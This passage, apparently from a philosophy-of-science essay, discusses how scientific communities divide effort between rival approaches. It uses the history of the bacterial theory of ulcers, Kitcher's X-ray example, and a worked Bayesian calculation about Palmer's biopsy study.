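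The search covered only English-language articles listed in one database, and it can't show how many people read or relied on Palmer's study, or when the bacterial theory lost its support. Even so, four articles out of 162 is strong evidence against the usual account. Radomski and colleagues add that a widely read study should also attract more critics, and that Palmer cited a paper in which A. Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had already warned about the stain. They know of no other historical case in which the rapid spread of a misleading result made scientists abandon a better theory. Geologists neglected continental drift, for example, but not for that reason.

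Their objection removes the best historical support for Zollman's claim about communication, but the revised history still illustrates how a community can follow early success too closely. Acid treatments helped patients, which was a good reason to develop them but a much weaker reason to think that bacteria played no part. Turck's and Rosenow's failures were evidence against particular bacteria and a particular route of infection, but people seem to have treated them as failures of the whole idea. Šešelja and Straßer have argued that the bacterial theory still deserved work in the 1950s, when researchers had ways to answer each of the main objections to it.

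### How much of the effort should move

In Kitcher's example, a first success for X-rays might raise their limit from 0.6 to 0.7 and lower that of model-building from 0.3 to 0.2. X-rays would then be three and a half times as promising as model-building, instead of twice as promising. But the best number of chemists using X-rays would rise only from about 57 to about 63. The success is a good reason for some chemists to change methods, but it would be a mistake for all of them to do so.

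The right share depends on the size of the community. If there were only ten chemists, with the original limits and the same value of k, all ten should use X-rays, because ten workers are too few for any of them to be wasted on either method. Particle physicists who can afford only one large collider are in a similar position with machines, but not with theories, since many theorists can work on different ideas at little expense.

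A community can often keep a small minority on the weaker approach with little loss to the stronger one. Moving five of the 100 chemists from X-rays to models lowers the chance that X-rays will succeed by about 0.1 percentage points and raises the community's overall chance of success by 6.5 points. These figures don't show which five should move. Some might volunteer because they doubt the majority view, or because they have a good way to test the alternative.

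Scientists considering abandoning a theory after an early failure should first ask how likely the failure would have been if the theory were true. Suppose a doctor in 1954 gave the bacterial theory a probability of 0.3. If Palmer's method had a 90 per cent chance of finding no bacteria even if the theory was true, and was certain to find none if it was false, his result should have lowered that probability only to about 0.28. If the method had only a 1 per cent chance of missing the bacteria, the same result should have lowered it to about 0.004. The large number of patients did not help, because examining more people protects against bad luck but not against a stain that hardly shows the bacteria. A few researchers repeating the biopsies with a silver stain could have found the mistake while everyone else went on treating acid.
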